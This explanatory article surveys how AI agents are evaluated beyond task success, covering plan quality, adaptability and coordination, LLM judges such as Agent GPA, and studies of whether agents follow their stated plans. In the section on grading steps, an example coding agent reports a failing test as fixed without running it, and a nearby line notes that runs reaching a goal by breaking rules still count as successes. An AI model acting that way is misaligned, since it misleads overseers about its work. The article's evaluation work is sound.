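# Evaluating AI agents by plan quality, adaptability and coordination

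## What task success leaves out and how the three components are defined

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that works toward a goal over several steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads the results, and chooses its next action. Researchers and developers mostly grade agents by whether they finish the task. A growing number also grade how agents behave along the way, often looking at three things: how good an agent's plans are, how well it adapts when something changes, and how well several agents work together.

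The word "agent" itself has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, set two company definitions side by side. OpenAI's stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and its own use of tools. For measurement the disagreement matters less than it might seem, because under either definition a tester ends up with the same raw material, the full record of a run. This record is the trajectory. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write it as

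$$\tau = (o_0,\; a_1, o_1,\; a_2, o_2,\; \dots,\; a_k, o_k)$$

The $a$ terms are the agent's actions, such as calling a tool, and the $o$ terms are what it receives, such as a tool's reply or a message from the user.

The task success rate ignores nearly all of this. A checker looks at the result of task $i$ and returns $s_i = 1$ if it meets the test's criterion and $s_i = 0$ if not. For $N$ tasks, in the notation of Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, the rate is the plain average:

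$$\text{SuccessRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Task success is a good place to start because it is what the user wants, and a program can often check it without judgement calls. Most public leaderboards still rank agents by a single outcome score, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). But that score is poor for diagnosis. Although Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat task completion as the essential measure in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, they note the complaint that it gives little insight into failures, especially on tests where most models score low.

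### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two travel-booking systems each attempt the same 100 bookings and each finish 60. In 40 of the runs a tool fails at some point, say because the airline's server times out. In the other 60 every tool works. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Finished, tool failure (of 40) | Finished, no tool failure (of 60) | Finished, all (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 24 | 36 | 60 |
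| System B | 4 | 56 | 60 |

System A finishes 60 percent of its bookings whether or not a tool fails. It plans badly, paying for a non-refundable hotel before checking that any flight arrives that day. System B plans well and finishes 56 of the 60 undisturbed bookings, but when the server times out, it repeats the same request until its budget runs out. A leaderboard would show a tie. An engineer would want to change how A plans and how B handles errors, while a customer whose airline connection never fails should buy B.

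Xu's recovery rate, the share of runs with at least one tool failure that still end in success, distinguishes the two systems. It is 60 percent for system A and 10 percent for system B. But A loses 40 percent of its bookings to bad plans even when no tool fails, so its 60 percent is not evidence of poor recovery. Dividing each recovery rate by the system's success rate in undisturbed runs corrects for this and gives 1.0 for A and about 0.11 for B. Lassiter and Bent call a ratio of this kind fault robustness. The tester runs every task once normally and once with deliberate tool faults, then divides the second success rate by the first and caps the result at 1. The faults are deliberate because tools that fail on their own may fail mostly on the harder tasks.

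Agents also tie in real comparisons. *Agentic Robotics*, a survey of robot agents by Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a study called RoboTeam in which four set-ups completed similar numbers of simulated tasks with several robot arms. The single agent used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes, by which providers usually bill) but took longer than the teams did.

Grading each step by itself doesn't help either. Upreti and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to repair a failing test. It changes a `<` to `<=`, sees a new error, edits the file again, accidentally restores the old `<`, and reports the test as fixed without running it. Each call might look reasonable, and the outcome shows only that the agent failed. Finding the mistake requires comparing the second edit with the first, which takes the whole trajectory. Task success can also overrate an agent,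 since a run that reaches its goal by breaking a rule counts in full.

### Plan quality, adaptability and coordination

**Plan quality** is how well the plan an agent states before its first action suits the goal and the available tools, whether or not the agent carries it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore gives the judge only the user's goal, the tools available at the time and the initial plan. A judge who knows that the task failed will tend to find fault with the plan, and the plan score then duplicates the success rate. This method is harder to apply to agents that never write a plan down. In that study, the judge then tries to infer a plan from the agent's opening reasoning, and reports that it found none if this fails.

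Plan adherence, which is separate from plan quality, is how closely the agent's actions follow its stated plan. System A may follow its bad plans exactly, which would give it high adherence but low plan quality.

**Adaptability** is how well an agent changes course during a run when tools fail, conditions change or new requirements appear, so that the situation no longer matches its expectations. Upreti and colleagues define a related term, "adaptive interaction", as revising strategy in response to feedback within the session. This excludes agents that repeat themselves regardless of feedback and agents that learn only between sessions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents working in a computer terminal, tests more narrowly whether an agent can reliably revise its strategy when its assumptions about the environment turn out to be false partway through. An agent can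 adapt by replanning, which means replacing or revising the plan during the run, or it can keep the plan and, for example, switch to a second airline's server.

Completing a task despite a disturbance does not by itself show that an agent is adaptable. If a tool breaks but the agent's plan never relied on it, the agent can finish without adjusting anything. Hu and colleagues make this point about robot benchmarks that report success under altered conditions. They argue that testers must also observe what the system chose to do before crediting it with adapting.

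**Coordination** is how well several agents divide work, share information and fit their actions together. It can matter at any stage of a run, but it does not apply to a single agent working alone. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and risk in multi-agent systems, gives examples of possible measures: the number of messages exchanged, the consistency of the agents' shared plans, and whether an agent that executes a plan follows the intent of the agent that wrote it. *DecArena* (2026) is a benchmark in which different agents hold different tools. Its collaboration score combines whether the system requested the remote tools the task required, received their results and used those results correctly. No collaboration is necessary if the first agent already holds every tool the task needs.

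A team can succeed and still coordinate badly. *Beyond Task Success* tests pairs of agents on layouts where either agent could finish alone, so the only reason to work together is to save effort. High success often came with redundant actions and requests that the partner answered late or never.

### Where the division comes from

No single author seems to have introduced these components as a set, and surveys divide up agent behaviour differently. Mohammadi and colleagues put planning and multi-agent collaboration under an agent's capabilities, but put recovery from changed conditions under reliability, next to consistency across repeated runs. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a five-level hierarchy by Ritchie and colleagues that runs from tool use through planning, adaptability and groundedness (keeping to the facts of the current context) to common-sense reasoning. It has no level for coordination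 between agents. Upreti and colleagues tie planning to adaptive interaction, so a weak first plan and a failure to revise it would be hard to tell apart in their profile. Their "multimodal coordination" means one agent combining several tools or kinds of input, not several agents working together.

Hu and colleagues come closest to covering all three components. They discuss planning, revision and coordination under one heading, and they recommend separately assessing the initial plan, task completion after conditions change, and the resources needed to revise the plan. However, they write about robots, and they use "coordination" to also include the link between a robot's decision-making and the controllers that move it.

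Benchmarks also mix planning with coordination. *SwarmBench* (2026) grades a lead agent on how it breaks up the task, hands out the pieces and combines the results, and breaking up the task is planning by most definitions. *MultiAgentBench* (2025) averages a communication score and a planning score to get its coordination score. Coordination scores from two benchmarks can therefore measure rather different things, so comparing them without reading the scoring rules is risky.

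### Three ways to turn a component into a number

The most flexible method is to have a judge read the trajectory and grade it against written criteria. Mohammadi and colleagues consider human graders the gold standard for subjective qualities, but people are slow and expensive. Checks written as code are cheap and repeatable, but too rigid for open-ended behaviour. LLM judges, language models instructed to score another model's output or trajectory, are therefore popular. They need no reference answer and can read thousands of runs. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) builds such judges for plans, among other things. It also cites a finding from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of LLM judges, that they often overestimate success and miss important details in long, complex records, which are the kind agents produce.

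Some precautions make a judge's scores more reliable. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* scores each quality in a separate call to the judge, so that one score is less likely to influence another. It uses a different judge when a model would otherwise grade itself, and it does not pool scores from different judges. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports a manual check of a subset of the judge's outputs, and *SwarmBench* compares its judge with human evaluation. Such human checks are valuable, but only for the kinds of trajectory they cover.

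A second way is to compare the run with a reference solution, a plan or action sequence that the tester knows to be good. Xu gives a simple formula. Call the agent's actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the steps of the reference plan $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and let $L$ be the length of the shorter sequence. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{number of positions } j \le L \text{ where } a_j = p_j}{L}$$

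So the score is the share of positions at which the agent's action equals the reference's step, up to the end of the shorter sequence. (With the agent's own plan in place of the reference, the same formula gives plan adherence in the sense above.)

A reference plan for a trip might be to search flights, search hotels, book a flight and then book a hotel. An agent that searches hotels before flights and then makes both bookings has done nothing wrong, but it scores 0.5 because only two of its four actions match the reference by position. An agent that checks the traveller's calendar and then follows the reference exactly scores 0, because the extra step shifts every later action by one position. An agent that searches flights and then gives up scores 1, because the shorter sequence has only one step and that step matches. Lassiter and Bent reprint this formula and describe it as the probability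 that the actions will complete the task, but it cannot be, because the agent that gave up scores 1 without completing the task.

Edit distance is a better comparison. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Divided by the length of the longer sequence, it is 0.2 for the calendar check and 0.75 for giving up, where 0 is a perfect match. It still counts the swapped searches as half wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues describe benchmarks that represent the plan as a graph of steps and dependencies, which could leave the order of the two searches open because neither depends on the other. But an agent that buys flight and hotel together as a package would still lose marks unless the reference allowed for packages. Any reference solution has this problem to some degree, though it is smallest when there are few sensible ways to do the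 task.

The third way is perturbation, in which the tester deliberately introduces a fault or change and measures the agent's response. Upreti and colleagues reason that if the tester holds the task fixed and makes one controlled change, any difference in behaviour can be attributed to that change. For adaptive interaction, they propose planting different kinds of error in the tools' replies and checking whether the agent's response varies with the kind of error and whether its plan changes. One possible score is how often the agent follows a failed approach with a different one. They propose only the design and leave the benchmark itself to future work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* builds such tests as pairs of tasks. The altered task breaks an assumption behind a known trajectory but keeps the same goal. That goal must remain achievable, because otherwise giving up could be the right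 response.

The score also depends on how results are averaged. Xu distinguishes average success over all perturbed versions from success on the worst version of each task. An agent that handles nine of ten perturbations on every task scores 0.9 by the first measure and 0 by the second.

Evaluators can test coordination by changing an agent's partner. Hu and colleagues note that comparisons with controlled partners help separate the benefit of coordination from the strength of the individual agents. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, a position paper, argues more generally for perturbing agents and observing them, as behavioural scientists do with other systems. The main drawbacks are that someone has to design the changes for each task, every change needs another run, and agents may respond differently to artificial faults than to those they meet in use.

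### When a score deserves trust

A score is reliable if repeated scoring or different scorers give the same result. It is valid if it measures the quality it is named for. An LLM judge that gives the same plan four out of five every time is reliable, but if it does so because the plan is long, the score is not a valid measure of plan quality. Scoring one trajectory twice tests the scorer, while running the task twice tests how consistent the agent is, so scores that differ between runs may not be the scorer's fault.

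Two statistics appear very often in this literature. A correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Chance-corrected agreement, usually measured with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. For example, two judges who each approve 90 percent of plans and agree on 85 percent of them have a kappa of only 0.17.

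*CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of simulated robots, illustrates one kind of validity check and its limits. It scores four coordination abilities: allocating tasks, ordering steps, keeping agents out of each other's way, and handing things over. On trajectories from one model, GPT-5.6, all the correlations between these scores lay between −0.10 and 0.16, and the paper concludes that the four are largely non-redundant. That conclusion is reasonable if each score is reliable. But scores made up mostly of random error would also correlate weakly, so low correlations alone cannot establish that the benchmark measures four distinct abilities.

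Dividing tasks by type does not separate the behaviours involved in completing them. Hu and colleagues report that on a test called Embodied Agent Arena, GPT-6 Astra solved 80.3 percent of planning tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 48.4 percent, while Opus led on manipulation tasks by 47.8 percent to 41.8 percent. These success rates are useful, but a model can fail a planning task for reasons other than a bad plan.

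The same questions therefore apply to every component score. Did the testers measure the component separately from success, or did the outcome affect the score? Would a second scoring give the same number? Does the score predict success, ideally on tasks other than the ones that produced it? Upreti and colleagues' proposal depends on a version of the last question. They argue that agents with equal success rates should have different profiles, and that these differences should predict different failures in use, but they have not yet tested this. A component score that fails this test might still describe something real about the agent, but it would be little help in choosing between two systems.

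## Agent GPA: scoring plans with LLM judges

Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) is a set of LLM judges that grade an agent's plans and actions as well as its final answer. Jia and colleagues published the first version in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* in October 2025. They compared their judges with errors that people had marked by hand, so their data show how well a judge can score a plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* takes its measures of plan quality and plan adherence from Agent GPA.

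Most of the team works for Snowflake, a data company with a commercial interest in the result. Snowflake offers the judges through TruLens, an open-source library, according to *What's Your Agent's GPA?*, a company blog post with nearly the same title as the paper. Some of the judges are also in private preview in Snowflake Intelligence, the company's agent for querying business data.

### The metrics and the 0 to 3 scale

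The framework has nine metrics. Three of them concern the final answer: whether it is correct, whether it is relevant to the request, and whether the information the agent retrieved supports it. The other six concern the run itself, and each has its own judge:

- **Plan quality:** does the plan suit the goal and the available tools?
- **Plan adherence:** did the agent do what it planned?
- **Tool selection:** did it choose a suitable tool for each subtask?
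- **Tool calling:** did it give the tools valid inputs and read their outputs correctly?
- **Logical consistency:** does each step follow from the instructions and from what the agent knew by then?
- **Execution efficiency:** did it avoid repeated or wasted steps?

Each judge reads the whole trajectory and returns a score from 0 to 3. The scoring instructions describe 0 and 3 in detail but treat 1 and 2 together as "middle scores". Much of the disagreement between the judges and human scorers was over whether to give a 1 or a 2, so Jia and colleagues merged those scores for one of their measures of agreement.

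The plan-quality judge first looks for a section labelled as a plan. If there is none, it uses the agent's opening reasoning, but it must not reconstruct a plan from the agent's actions. It then checks whether the tools in the plan exist and are used as their descriptions allow, whether a better tool was available, and whether any steps look for information already in the request. A plan scores 3 if its steps are clear, necessary and feasible with the available tools, and 0 if it does not address the request or could not fulfil it.

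The judge should grade the first plan without considering what happened next, but it also sees the rest of the run, and the only safeguard is an instruction to ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* withholds the execution from its judge, which is safer.

Revised plans count toward the same score. To score them, the judge does look at the run, because it has to identify why the agent revised its plan and whether the new plan addresses that problem. This is useful for debugging, but it mixes plan quality with adaptability. An agent with an excellent first plan and a clumsy response to a broken tool could get the same score of 2 as an agent with a mediocre plan that never needed revising.

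### Scoring one plan

The instructions for the plan-quality judge include a real plan as an example. The agent had to find a contributor to OpenCV, an image-processing library, who shares a name with a former Chinese head of government. The contributor had to have worked on the version that added support for a model called Mask R-CNN. In shortened form, the plan was:

1. Search for the version that added Mask R-CNN support.
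2. Get that version's change history and list the contributors.
3. Pick out names that might be transliterated from Chinese.
4. Find a list of former Chinese heads of government in Latin spelling.
5. Compare the two lists.
6. Check the match against both sources.
7. Give the name as the answer.

This plan is easy to find, and it doesn't look up anything already in the request. The order makes sense, although step 3 is arguably unnecessary because step 5 compares the names anyway. The flaw noted in the example is that no step names a tool, so the agent may follow the plan without using one.

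The example has no score. Under the original scoring instructions, such a plan would score somewhere in the middle. Under a later version, a plan scores 2 if some steps lack a tool and 1 if this happens often. No step in the example names a tool, so it would probably score 1 under the later version.

The concern is real for this agent, though the judgment seems harsh for a plan that most people would find sensible. The example comes from a dataset of agent errors described in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). *TRAIL* also shows an error in which an agent said it would call its search agent but only printed the request on the screen.

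Suppose the first search fails and the agent writes the same seven steps again. Jia and colleagues treat an unchanged plan after a failure as a flaw in itself, and a revision that repeats the same critical mistakes should score 0. The judge then has to give a single score covering both the reasonable first plan and the useless second one, and the instructions contain no formula for combining them.

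### The validation on 281 errors

TRAIL contains 148 trajectories with 841 errors, which four annotators with experience in software and debugging marked by hand. Each trajectory took them 30 to 40 minutes. Jia and colleagues worked mainly with 117 of these, in which Hugging Face's Open Deep Research agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, answers questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching and reading files. In this system, a manager agent writes a plan and passes tasks to a search agent, which makes its own plans.

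Jia and colleagues tuned their judges' instructions on 58 of the trajectories and kept the other 59, with 281 errors, for testing. People checked whether a judge had identified each error and whether it had cited the step where the error occurred. For comparison, the researchers ran TRAIL's own judge, a single model that looks for every kind of error in one pass. They ran it with and without a description of how the agent works.

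| | Errors found (of 281) | Errors located (of 281) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent GPA, six judges together | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |
| Single judge, best result | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |

The difference was largest for errors of low and medium impact. The six judges found 81 percent of the low-impact errors, such as formatting mistakes, and 97 percent of the medium-impact ones, while the single judge found at most 30 and 44 percent. Describing the agent to the single judge barely changed how many errors it found but raised the share it located from 31 to 49 percent.

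These are large gains, and dividing up the judge's work has helped elsewhere too. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess each step separately and added some assessments of the whole run. On TRAIL's GAIA trajectories, the annotators had marked 82 percent of the steps flagged this way, compared with 29 percent of those flagged when GPT-5.4 judged the whole trajectory in one pass. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells a competing product.

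The 82 percent is not comparable with Agent GPA's 86 percent, because it is the share of flagged steps that were correctly flagged, while the 86 percent is the share of known errors that the judges located. Madvil and colleagues also decline to compare the two systems because Agent GPA's judges were tuned on part of TRAIL and tested only on the rest. Holding back test data is good practice, but both parts come from the same agent, so the judges could do worse on an agent that fails in other ways.

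### Precision, recall and pooled judges

The two kinds of percentage have standard names. Recall is the share of real errors that a judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all real errors}} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{all flags}}$$

The 95 percent figure is recall, the share of errors that at least one of the six judges caught. Recall doesn't include false alarms, so a judge that flagged every step would have perfect recall and be useless. Pooling judges raises recall even when each judge is poor. If six judges each caught 40 percent of errors independently, together they would catch $1 - 0.6^6$, or about 95 percent, but the pooled results would also include all their false alarms.

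Agent GPA's judges are much better than that on the errors they are meant to catch. But in the comparison, Agent GPA gets six passes over each trajectory and the baseline gets one. Running the general judge six times and pooling its flags would show how much of the gain comes from specialisation rather than extra attempts. Snowflake advertises the 95 and 86 percent figures without giving precision.

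The results for the separate judges are more informative. The last two columns of the table below show Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among five scorings of the same trajectory by the same judge, and Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judge and human scores. Both measures, introduced earlier, correct for chance agreement.

| Judge | Errors it should catch | Recall | Precision | Alpha, repeated scoring | Kappa, against humans |
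|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 128 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| **Plan quality** | **14** | **0.71** | **0.37** | **0.63** | **0.50** |

(An error can fall to more than one judge, so the counts add up to more than 281.)

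### Why plan quality is the weakest part

Plan quality ranks last in every column. The judge found 10 of the 14 plan-quality errors and located 8. It did better on the trajectories used for tuning, with a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.68, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it may not generalise well.

With so few plan errors, the headline result is also weak evidence of how well the judges assess plans. The total could still have been 95 percent if the plan-quality judge had found nothing and the other five had found everything else. Plan errors are rare partly because of what TRAIL's annotators were looking for. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42 percent of all errors in the dataset. Its planning categories cover lost context, repeated tool calls, drifting from the goal and poor handling of subtasks, but none of them is simply a bad initial plan. People who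 mark errors step by step may also blame the step where a plan failed rather than the plan itself.

Jia and colleagues offer two explanations for the low precision. They say 14 errors are too few for a stable estimate, which is clearly right. Even for recall, finding 10 of 14 errors is compatible with a true rate of about 45 to 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval). They also say TRAIL's annotations are incomplete. When they reviewed the output by hand, they saw judges flag real errors that the annotators had missed, and they write that such flags count as false alarms.

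The second explanation does not fit the published figures. A recall of 0.71 on 14 errors means the judge flagged 10 correctly, and a precision of 0.37 then means it made 27 flags, 17 of them wrong. Adding the 4 missed errors gives 21 mistakes. The reported accuracy of 0.925 matches 21 mistakes in 281 cases, and 281 is the number of annotated errors. The figures for the other five judges also fit a total of 281 cases.

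So the 17 false alarms appear to be errors that annotators marked but that belong to a different judge, such as a bad tool call that the plan-quality judge also flagged. The calculation doesn't seem to include flags on steps with no annotated error.

If this reading is correct, missing annotations cannot explain the low precision. The figure would mean that most of the known errors the plan-quality judge caught were not about the plan. This would be expected, because the judge can see the whole run and has only an instruction to ignore it. How often the judge objects to something that isn't an error would remain unknown.

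Agreement with human scorers was moderate. On a three-level version of the scale, the judge gave the same score as people for 69 percent of trajectories. On the original scale, which has four possible scores, the correlation was 0.67 and the judge was within one point of the human score 97 percent of the time. Being within one point is a lenient test on this scale, because a judge that always gave a 1 would pass on every plan except those that people gave a 3.

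Jia and colleagues also call plan quality the most independent of their metrics, because its judge's flags hardly correlate with those of the other judges (between −0.12 and 0.15). As with CoCoBench's scores, low correlations alone are weak evidence of a distinct quality, and the plan quality judge is the least consistent of the six. These tests also don't show whether agents with better-scored plans finish more tasks.

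### Optimising the judge's instructions

Prompt optimisation automates the work of improving a model's instructions. A program tries different versions, scores each on example data, and develops the better ones further. Jia and colleagues used it to make the judges catch more errors and score more consistently.

GEPA improved the plan-quality judge by having a language model review the judge's results and rewrite its instructions. With generic instructions, the judge caught 33 percent of the plan errors in the test set. Handwritten additions raised this to 52 percent, and GEPA's version reached 76 percent. These are averages over three runs on only 14 errors, so the increase from 33 to 76 percent amounts to about six more errors caught.

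In this experiment, another language model checked the judge's work, and it was stricter than people. Human reviewers had credited the judge with 71 percent for the same handwritten instructions, 19 percentage points more than the model did. That gap is as large as the difference the handwritten additions made.

GEPA's version also has a note about plans that don't name a tool for each step, which is the flaw in the OpenCV example. The optimiser may have learned what TRAIL's annotators tend to mark, which is not necessarily what makes a plan good. For example, if an agent has only one search tool, its plan hardly needs to name it.

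Consistency was the other problem. When the judge scored the same trajectory five times, its scores typically varied by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point out of 3. Jia and colleagues used OpenEvolve, a program that keeps a population of candidate instructions and has a language model produce variations of the most promising ones. It tests each candidate by scoring 15 trajectories five times each. In slightly condensed notation, a candidate's fitness is

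$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{w_t}{1+\sigma_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of trajectories and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the five scores for trajectory $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 1 if the average score is within 0.2 of a reference score $g_t$. For larger differences it falls steadily, down to 0.5 at a difference of 0.5, and stays at 0.5 beyond that. A candidate does best if its scores vary little and are close to the reference.

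This made the judge's scores more consistent, with alpha rising from 0.63 to 0.81 and the typical variation falling to 0.08. But the reference score $g_t$ is the judge's own average score under its original instructions, not a human score. If the original judge overrated long plans, the optimiser would reward a new judge that overrated them just as much, but more consistently.

Some of the new rules would increase agreement whether or not the scores were right. The new scale sets fixed scores for some kinds of plan, such as 2.7 for a solid plan with one minor flaw, and the judge must choose the lower range when in doubt. The higher alpha is therefore evidence that the scores are more reliable, but it doesn't show that they are more valid.

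### When the agent shows no plan

Open Deep Research suits this method unusually well because it labels its plans. Many agents don't write down a plan, or they hide their reasoning from the user, which leaves the judge with nothing to grade. Jia and colleagues also tested their judges on TRAIL's coding agent and on 17 trajectories from Snowflake Intelligence, but those results cover metrics such as logical consistency and execution efficiency, not plan quality. The evidence on plan quality therefore comes from one research agent running on one model.

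Scoring programs differ in what they do when they find no plan. Jia and colleagues' original instructions tell the judge to report that it cannot find one, but don't specify a score. The version from OpenEvolve assigns 0. The *Plan Quality* metric in DeepEval, a widely used library for testing language-model applications, assigns 1, a perfect score. According to DeepEval's documentation, unexpected perfect scores usually mean the recorded run doesn't show the agent's planning steps.

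The choice can matter more than the plans do. Take 100 runs of which 60 show a plan, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

| Rule for the 40 runs without a plan | Average plan quality |
|---|---|
| Score them 1 | 0.82 |
| Leave them out | 0.70 |
| Score them 0 | 0.42 |

Under DeepEval's rule, a developer could raise an agent's plan quality score by hiding its reasoning. Scoring runs without a visible plan as 0 penalises agents that plan well without showing it. Leaving those runs out is the most defensible option, provided the developer also reports how many runs had a visible plan. Even then, the average may mislead if agents write plans mainly for harder tasks.

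Another solution is to ask for the plan before anything runs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a request and a list of tools and required a complete plan, including each tool call. Every model then has a plan to score, and the outcome cannot influence the judge because there is no outcome yet.

Their judge also receives a reference answer, although a plan can differ from it and still count as correct. Agent GPA's plan-quality judge does not need a reference answer.

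Sun and colleagues report two scores for each model: the share of plans that are fully correct, and an average grade from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. GPT-4o's complete plans averaged 0.62, but only 19.5 percent of them were fully correct. Averages on Agent GPA's 0 to 3 scale can also hide how few plans are fully correct, because a plan with one fatal gap may still earn a middle score. Asking for a plan has a drawback, because a model may plan differently on request than in ordinary use, where it can take a step, look at the result and decide what to do next.

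## Do agents follow their plans, and do better plans succeed more often?

A high plan score means little if the agent ignores the plan, or if agents with better plans don't finish more tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, published in September 2026, tested for both problems with three language models on four benchmarks. The agents often departed from their plans, and plan scores hardly predicted success. But the finding about departures depends on a strict definition of following a plan, and the finding about success comes from plans that mostly scored well.

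### Plans as advice and plans as programs

The tasks came from ALFWorld (134 household chores in a simulated home described in text), Mind2Web (1,341 tasks on websites), WebArena (204 more web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real bug reports from software projects). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B worked under three conditions:

- **No plan:** the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, in a loop known as ReAct.
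- **Plan as context:** the model first writes a plan, then runs the same loop with the plan in its prompt. Nothing makes it follow the plan.
- **Enforced plan:** a program takes the model through the plan.

How the program does this depends on the kind of plan. With a *predefined* plan, the model chooses all the steps in advance and never changes them. With a *sequential* plan, it can revise the remaining steps after each result. A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into subgoals, which a coordinating model assigns to workers. In *search*, the model writes up to four alternative plans, and the program runs each one from a fresh start. A judge then picks the most promising run without being told which runs succeeded.

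The model can choose which kind of plan to use, but the researchers also made it use each kind on every task to compare the kinds.

They defined three measures. Plan quality is a judge's score for the initial plan, on a 0 to 3 rubric adapted from Agent GPA. Plan adherence is the share of the plan's executable steps that the agent completes. Plan-order faithfulness is a yes-or-no measure of whether the agent carries out every step in the stated order.

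One ALFWorld plan, for example, was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found a mug, then did everything else as planned. The run counts as faithful because the rule allows extra actions between steps. If the agent had skipped the cleaning, the run would have counted as unfaithful, even if the agent had completed the other five steps.

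### How often agents kept to a plan

The researchers measured order faithfulness only for plans given as context, since the program guarantees it for enforced plans. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent carried out the whole plan in order:

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
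| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The range of 22 to 45 percent given in the study's abstract for the first three benchmarks excludes Gemma's 12.1 percent on SWE-bench. Plans on WebArena averaged 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than on Mind2Web or SWE-bench, although the study attributes the higher figures on WebArena to short plans.

Agents kept to long plans much less often than to short ones. On ALFWorld, the percentages were:

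| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| 6–7 | 21.4 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 8–10 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Some of this decline is expected because longer plans offer more chances to miss a step. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of carrying out each step, regardless of plan length, it would complete about 37 percent of plans with four or five steps and 24 percent of plans with six or seven. DeepSeek's figures are close to these, so it may be no more likely to miss a given step in a longer plan. Qwen's and Gemma's completion rates dropped much further, which suggests that they lost track of longer plans or had reason to abandon them.

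The all-or-nothing rule also counts sensible changes as failures. At least 107 of DeepSeek's 134 ALFWorld plans in each run were sequential, and the purpose of a sequential plan is to let the agent revise later steps. An agent that finds both pillows on the same armchair has no reason to search the room again for the second one, even if its plan includes that step.

People also disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same answer for 71, a kappa of only 0.35. The automatic checker's agreement with them was about as low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34. The checker is therefore about as good as a third annotator, but that is a low standard here. The exact percentages in both tables deserve little weight, although the drop from short to long plans is probably too large for the checker's errors to explain.

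### Does following the plan help?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *From Plan to Action*, with 21,120 runs of a coding agent. The agent's instructions already contained a plan, so it did not write its own. The plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and test the fix. Liu and colleagues ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations on the plan.

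Their compliance score gives partial credit. Let $m$ be the number of phases in the plan and $c$ the number that appear in the run. Let $r$ be the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, and $u$ the number of kinds of activity outside the plan. Then

$$\text{compliance} = \left(\frac{c}{m}\cdot\frac{r}{m}\cdot\frac{m}{m+u}\right)^{1/3}$$

An agent that finds the code and then fixes it without writing any tests has $c = r = 2$ and $u = 0$, so it scores 0.63. An agent that goes through all four phases but writes its first test before reading the code has $r = 3$ and scores 0.91. Skipping a phase lowers the score a lot because it reduces both $c$ and $r$.

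This score is far easier to apply consistently than order faithfulness. A program labels each action with a phase, and on 320 sampled actions, its labels and those of two people agreed with a kappa of 0.99. Deciding whether an action edits code or runs a test is much simpler than deciding whether a whole run followed a freely worded plan.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to be clear. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed, though this could be chance. It tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug when the bug was easy and follow the plan more closely when the bug was hard, so its compliance partly reflected the bug's difficulty.

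Changing the plan is a better test, because each model then works on the same bugs with different instructions. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Leaving out one phase, either the reproducing test or the final check, reduced the number of bugs fixed more overall than removing the whole plan. Some of that reduction had little to do with planning. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproducing test from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 began to write its tool calls in the wrong format, which affected 349 of its 497 runs.

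Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The reminders may therefore have worked partly by keeping the agent on task, whether or not it followed the plan more closely.

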